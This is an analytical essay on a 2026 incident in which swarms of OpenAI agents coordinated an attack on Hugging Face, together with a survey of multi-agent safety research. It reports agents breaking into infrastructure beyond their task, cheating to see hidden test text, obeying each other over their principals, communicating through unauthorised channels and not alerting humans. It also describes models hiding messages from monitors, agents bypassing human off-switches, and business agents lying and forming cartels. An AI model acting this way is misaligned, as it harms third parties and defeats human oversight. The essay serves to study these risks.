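The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). While it was active, the coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, where participants specialised in particular "lanes", which many chose without waiting for an order. The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined the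 attack in its busiest hour. It listed an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining for only 25 of them, and interest in the scoring for 97.

The coordinator gave some agents the job of recruiting others. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left, which had the least to lose, to volunteer. This also made new kinds of experiment possible, including some that produced a result only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. An agent working alone could never have learned from those.

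The other agents learned from failures too. Early on, one agent urged another to try something risky on its own system. The second agent announced the experiment, promised to report back and was not heard from again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. The novices in GoalCycle had benefited similarly when they let an expert take the penalties.

The group's judgement was uneven. When the agents' virtual computers began to restart for no obvious reason, agents suggested that a lack of memory was the cause, then dropped the idea as counterexamples came in. But after two large waves of restarts, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, and no wave came at that time.

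### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents using the same files and tools could easily spoil each other's work, so they developed rules. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and only a file's "owner" was supposed to change it.

In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule about owners. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

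The rules worked less well when agents were in a hurry. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite HOLD. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue: "They ignored our pause requests." The board had no penalty for breaking a rule, so following the rules was voluntary.

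Anyone could also post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unintended action. Soon afterwards, agents began to use digital signatures. An agent published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from whoever had published it. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows who wrote a message but not whether the writer is right, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, within five days this group had started to build one of the institutions that help people decide whom to trust, which Anthropic had described its own agents as lacking.

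### A mailbox invented twice

Wijk and colleagues traced how the agents invented and spread one convention, the personal mailbox. At first, all messages went into one public list. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a separate space for messages to itself. It announced the space on the board, mentioning how long the main list had become, but nobody ever posted there.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same problem and created its own inbox, apparently without knowing about the first one. It asked others to reply there. A few minutes later, it wanted to answer an agent called 23619B in the same way, but 23619B had no inbox yet, so 23619E used the main list. After another five hours, 23619B posted in 23619E's inbox and created one for itself, which 23619E began to use.

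The first clear case of copying came later that day. An agent opened an inbox, and seven minutes later another agent inspected it, reasoned that an inbox would be shorter to read than the full list, and made its own. That inbox eventually held 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

The double invention is less surprising given that the agents were copies of one model facing the same problem. Similarly, 18 of Anthropic's agents chose the same name for their code. Getting others to join in was harder, since a mailbox is useless until another agent posts in it. The second attempt probably succeeded because 23619E and 23619B appear to have shared a task, which gave them a reason to keep writing to each other. The two of them kept the convention going until other agents noticed it.

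After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and seem to have taken up signing from the group that invented the practice. This looks like cultural transmission, but Wijk and colleagues did not pursue it because it fell outside the period they had agreed to investigate.

### The few that declined

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It took the behaviour of others as a reason to act, as the GoalCycle3D agent did when it followed a bot along the wrong route.

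Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept taking part but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's post quotes others that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Neither account gives the number of refusals, so it is unclear how rare they were.

The veto rule also enforced an ethical limit at least once. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent, which was probably itself taking part in the attack, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

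A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few raised the matter on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### What OpenAI's training may have taught

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in groups. With an official collaboration tool, a model can start several subagents, give each part of a job and exchange information with them. In the alignment section of its technical report, OpenAI states that some agents learned during training to improvise other ways to communicate, even when the tool was switched off. It believes this began "due to generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool".

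According to OpenAI, this began when an agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that others were present and use the same system to contact them. Training then reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

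Agents had been using an earlier unofficial board since May, and the internal model was trained during that period. It may have learned to use such boards directly, by using one, as well as by generalising from authorised teamwork. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects.

The test conditions also mattered. The agents had very large budgets and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That result concerns only break-ins and does not show whether the agents would also have cooperated less.

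### Why agents gave up their own chances

The hardest behaviour to explain is self-sacrifice, which here meant running an experiment for the group that might end an agent's run or make it fail its task. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, has criticised the human-like framing of the incident. The agents used the word themselves, along with "permadeath", but it needs care because a run that ends early leaves the model unchanged.

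A small example shows why ordinary training should discourage such behaviour. Suppose six agents each have a 20 per cent chance of passing, and a pass earns 1. One of them can run an experiment, but only by giving up its own chance of passing. The experiment has a 50 per cent chance of success, and if it succeeds, every other agent's chance of passing rises to 60 per cent.

| Expected reward | Nobody volunteers | One agent volunteers |
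|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each of the others | 0.2 | 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.4 |
| All six together | 6 · 0.2 = 1.2 | 5 · 0.4 = 2.0 |

The volunteer loses 0.2 and the group gains 0.8. If training rewards each agent for its own result, volunteering earns an agent less, so it becomes less likely. With a team reward, volunteering raises every agent's reward from 1.2 to 2.0, so it becomes more likely. An agent trained this way might keep volunteering in a test that scores each agent separately.

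Much of the behaviour fits this first hypothesis. Agents were excited to find one another, shared results freely and weighed the group's benefit against their own. The first agents volunteered soon after another agent suggested the experiments, before the coordinator began assigning them. Later, an agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used a team reward in its multi-agent training. Its explanation covers the improvised communication but does not mention sacrifice.

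The second hypothesis is that agents had learned to obey one another. A subagent may see only a small part of a job. If its reward depends on whether the whole job succeeds, the simplest lesson may be to do whatever other agents ask, without working out who benefits. Some evidence supports this. One volunteer wrote, "We should obey collective." Another agent stopped because it had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

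Obedience doesn't explain the volunteers who acted without orders, or an agent that proposed one of the risky experiments and later withdrew from it. It estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent and the chance of any benefit at less than 5 per cent. Other cases fit both hypotheses. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. After a recruiter reminded it of its promise and argued that the information would save hundreds of others, the agent apparently went ahead, citing fairness and the benefit to the group.

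*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* offers a third explanation, that the agents were acting in their own interest. In the example above, suppose the six agents could bind themselves to draw lots for the volunteer. Before the draw, each would expect

(1/6) · 0 + (5/6) · 0.4 ≈ 0.33

which is better than 0.2. But the agents had no means of binding themselves, and a volunteer that had already lost the draw would do better by backing out. The post's author later accepted that common forms of reinforcement learning may not produce this kind of reasoning, and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

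The volunteers' beliefs partly explain their choice. Many had seen the hidden text by cheating and thought this had already ruined their chances of passing. If the volunteer in the example believes it has a 1 per cent chance of passing, it expects to lose only 0.01 by volunteering, so a slight inclination to help or obey is enough. The belief was wrong. They could have handed in the text and passed, so they gave up much more than they thought.

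Models may also cooperate more readily with copies of themselves. *Liquid intelligence* reports that GPT Sol became more cooperative in a game about contributing to a common fund when it knew it was playing against itself. The post describes the team-reward hypothesis as doubtful but hard to rule out. Its experiment can't settle the question, because GPT Sol's own training may have included a team reward, and a different model drove most of the incident.

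The two main hypotheses could both be right, since rewarding an agent for the success of a whole job might teach it to value the group's results and to obey the group's members. But if agents care about the group's results, they should volunteer more often when more agents stand to benefit, even if nobody asks them. If they are obeying, the number of beneficiaries should matter less than whether another agent gives an order. An experiment could vary the number of beneficiaries and the presence of an order separately, but OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it.

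The answer affects which remedy would work. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That training should help if the agents were obeying one another, but it would do less to stop an agent that volunteers without being asked.

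## Whether socially competent agents are safer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared results, divided up the work and made rules for handling one another's files. A less socially competent group would probably have done less damage. But agents that lack social competence cause trouble too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept reacting to each other in 2011 until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million.

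### How social skill could prevent harm

Much AI safety research tries to make a machine do what its user wants, which Dafoe and colleagues call the "vertical" coordination problem. Solving it still leaves a "horizontal" problem between users whose interests differ, since two perfectly obedient assistants can lead their users into a dispute.

Their example is a car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car could make room, but has reason to only if the first will keep crossing rather than stay in front of it. If the first car's agent can explain what it intends and be believed, it gets across and the other car loses almost nothing. Agents might also help people cooperate. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could search a wider range of compromises than human negotiators can, monitor agreements and mediate. Dafoe and colleagues point to pandemics, where every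 country would gain from pooling supplies but each has reason to fear that the others will back out in a crisis. The pandemic example shows why cooperation matters, but it isn't evidence that AI would help.

How much harm better social skills would prevent depends on the kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict, where their goals differ, and collusion, where they cooperate when they shouldn't. They expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing the goals that cause these failures.

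### The same skills used against others

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative skills can do harm. Cooperation benefits those who take part, sometimes by taking from everyone else, as when bidders rig an auction or students share answers in an exam. The OpenAI agents did something very like sharing exam answers. Social skills also help with coercion, because someone who understands another person's needs knows what to threaten as well as what to offer. Cooperation is hard to separate from coercion and competition, because it often depends on punishing those who break the rules, and competition between groups helps teach their members to cooperate.

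Even so, they propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off. Cooperation helps the participants by definition, and they think this will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both take lessons remain evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also argue from history that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

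The chess argument holds only if both sides get training. A person negotiating with a company's agent may have had none, and Hammond and colleagues warn that larger models may find it easier to deceive smaller ones. The historical argument is weaker still, because the fact that a group prevailed is little evidence of how it treated outsiders. Some states grew large by conquest.

The best reply to the case against social skills is that some of the harm requires very little social skill. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which simple reinforcement learners, each trained independently, learned to collude on prices. Anthropic's agents matched prices without exchanging a message. Keeping agents socially inept would therefore give up many of the benefits without preventing this kind of collusion. The reply doesn't apply to manipulation, though, because reliably deceiving people requires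 some idea of what they believe.

### Favouring skills that help more than they harm

Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. One candidate is "cheap talk", messages that don't commit anyone to anything, because a listener who gains nothing from them can ignore them.

Being better at modelling others' beliefs doesn't clearly make agents more cooperative. A driver who can tell that a pedestrian hasn't noticed the car will slow down, but the same insight can help a pickpocket. More of this skill can even undermine cooperation between honest players. Suppose two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, they have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. If both foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues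 note that this argument reaches the first round only if the players can reason through about as many levels of "she knows that I know" as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply may cooperate for much of the game.

An agent that can make credible commitments could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by binding itself to cooperate if the other player does, but it could just as easily bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose agent A demands 3 units from agent B and threatens to do damage that would take 5 from B and 1 from A. If A can't bind itself, B can ignore the threat, because carrying it out would only make A worse off. If A can, B does better to hand over 3 than to lose 5.

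Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation. That works in this example, since B would never consent to the threat but would gladly sign an agreement to cooperate. But the requirement doesn't protect people who aren't asked for their consent. For example, sellers can all agree on a minimum price, and their customers then pay more.

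Commitments can also conflict with human control. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. Their example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

Dafoe and colleagues do not discuss the downsides of teaching, but the same test applies to it. In its favour, teaching spreads skills instead of concentrating them, as the chess argument requires. But agents can teach each other anything, including how to break into a system. A teacher also has to find out what a student believes and what would change the student's mind, just as a manipulator does.

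The difference between teaching and persuasion depends largely on the teacher's goal. Macina and colleagues rewarded their tutor when students solved a new problem without seeing the tutor's earlier words. Rewarding it when students agreed with it would have trained it to persuade. Teaching therefore does best on this test in subjects where students can check what they learn, such as mathematics, and worse on questions of politics or taste.

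Whether the skills of commitment and teaching make agents safer depends in large part on the conditions of use, such as who has to consent or what the teacher's reward measures. This limits how much a developer can improve safety by choosing which skills to train.

### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

Agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study this problem for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the original game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty gives a robot a reason to let a person decide. The new version has two agents, each with its own plan, that choose simultaneously whether to act, wait for the person's decision or switch themselves off. The person knows what the plans are worth but sometimes chooses badly.

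In their example, two agents each run an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, and both know they disagree. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first. "Launches" means the agent overrides the manager's off switch.

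| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 prefers to wait if agent 2 is off, by 0.49 to 0.48, but prefers to launch if agent 2 waits or launches. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better to launch too. The only stable outcome is that both launch and bypass the manager, although either would have waited if the other had been off. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

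The margins are thin enough to raise the suspicion that the numbers were picked to make the point. The paper's general formula shows that there is more to it. When an agent's estimate follows a bell curve, it defers if its expected gain or loss is no greater than

σ² / 2β

where σ² is the variance, a measure of its uncertainty, and β measures how error-prone the person is. Both are 1 here, so the limit is 0.5, and an agent expecting 0.48 defers when the other is off. If agent 2 launches, what matters to agent 1 is how much its own launch changes the result:

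(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 · 0.48 + 0.4 · 0.48 = 0.384. The variance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the limit falls to 0.16. Sharing the budget has reduced the expected gain by a fifth but the variance by about two thirds, which leaves much less doubt for the manager to resolve. Applying the formula to both agents shows that launching together is stable whenever each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much. With the other switched off, each would defer up to 0.5. A test of one agent at a time would miss the whole range in between.

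Corrigibility does carry over to any number of agents if the values of their actions add up, because each agent's contribution is then the same whatever the others do. But even a small interaction between their actions can break this. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects its launch to add 0.55 when the other agent launches too, and it stops deferring.

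In some cases, trust would solve the problem. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Let q be the probability that the other system acts. The expected payoff is 6 − 4q for waiting and 4 − q for acting, so a system should wait if q is below two thirds. Trust would not help the advertising agents, because agent 1 prefers to launch even if it is certain that agent 2 will wait.

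The model leaves out much of what socially competent agents could do. Its agents can't talk, and neither takes the other's disagreement as a reason to reconsider. If they compared their evidence, they might both end up waiting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also shows that designers can get agents to defer in particular cases by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and the human's rationality. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* found that even a single agent may avoid shutdown when it knows things the human doesn't.

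### Other ways in which groups fail

Agents that are competent individually can still fail as a group. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two were paired in a simulation, neither could tell which rule the other was following, and they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

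Collusion is a particular concern where developers use one model to watch another. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which one model hid a message in ordinary text for another to decode while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 got the message through undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the older GPT-2 couldn't do it. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, and the researchers had told them to hide the message, so the result shows that they could collude but not that they were inclined to. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the question more pressing.

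More speculatively, a group might come to pursue goals that none of its members has. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced agents. The July 2026 incident comes closer but isn't a clear case, because many of the agents individually wanted to know how the test was scored.

### What different kinds of training may teach

If groups have their own ways of failing, it matters how developers train agents to work in them. In August 2026, Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argued for the Cooperative AI Foundation that each way of rewarding agents brings its own hazards:

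| What training rewards | Possible hazards |
|---|---|
| The group's success | Agents abandon their own task for the group's, and send compressed messages that people can't easily follow |
| Each agent's judged contribution | Agents free-ride, exaggerate their part or hide their work so that others can't take credit |
| Success against other agents | Agents deceive, threaten and exploit each other, or seek power over them |

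The evidence is strongest for competitive settings. Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one in business tasks and one in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, but removing them together doesn't show which one caused it.

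Anderson's argument about cooperative training relies on OpenAI's belief that training models as subagents made them more likely to defer to other agents. The hazards of rewarding agents for their contributions are predicted rather than observed, but the reasoning is plausible. A program can calculate what each agent added in a simulator, but in open-ended work somebody has to judge this from what the agents show, so an agent can gain by looking useful.

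An agent that holds firmly to its own task is harder for a rogue group to recruit, but may also be harder for its user to correct. Anderson also doubts that adding a model to penalise bad behaviour would be enough. If the behaviour still leads to high rewards, agents are under pressure to make it subtler, or even to collude to hide it from the grading model.

Careful design could counter some of these tendencies. Hammond and colleagues suggest training agents with varied partners, in situations where cooperation is beneficial and gradually becomes harder. They also propose tests in which an agent appears able to cheat the others unobserved, which would help show whether it is inclined to cooperate or does so only when watched.

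### How likely is joint training?

Developers have strong commercial reasons to train agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that agents working in parallel can try different approaches to a hard problem, finish separable tasks sooner and avoid filling one model's memory with everything at once. On Anthropic's own research test, a team of Claude agents did 90.2 per cent better than a single Claude Opus 4. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so part of the gain came from doing more work.

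At the time, developers mostly coordinated such teams with detailed instructions that set each agent's role and even the number of agents to start. Epoch AI expected training to replace these instructions, much as it had made it unnecessary to tell a model to "think step by step". Trained agents could decide for themselves how to divide a job and resolve clashes. Epoch AI acknowledged that some customers would not pay for the extra tokens, and that only jobs that split into fairly independent parts would gain much. It thought most economically important work splits this way, but called the exact share an open question.

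The forecast was that a major laboratory might announce such training within a year or two. A year later it was at least partly right, since OpenAI had trained its models with its collaboration tool. Forkast describes another OpenAI system, Sol Ultra, as having a multi-agent system built into the model, but this product description doesn't establish how OpenAI trained it. According to Anderson, public information as of late August 2026 showed only subagent training. Anderson thought Anthropic was probably doing the same but had no confirmation.

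That leaves out how the laboratories reward agents that train together, which is the detail that matters most for the hazards in the table. Safety testing has also lagged. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in the reports developers publish with new models: some basic tests of ability in the Claude Opus 5 report, and Vending Bench Arena.
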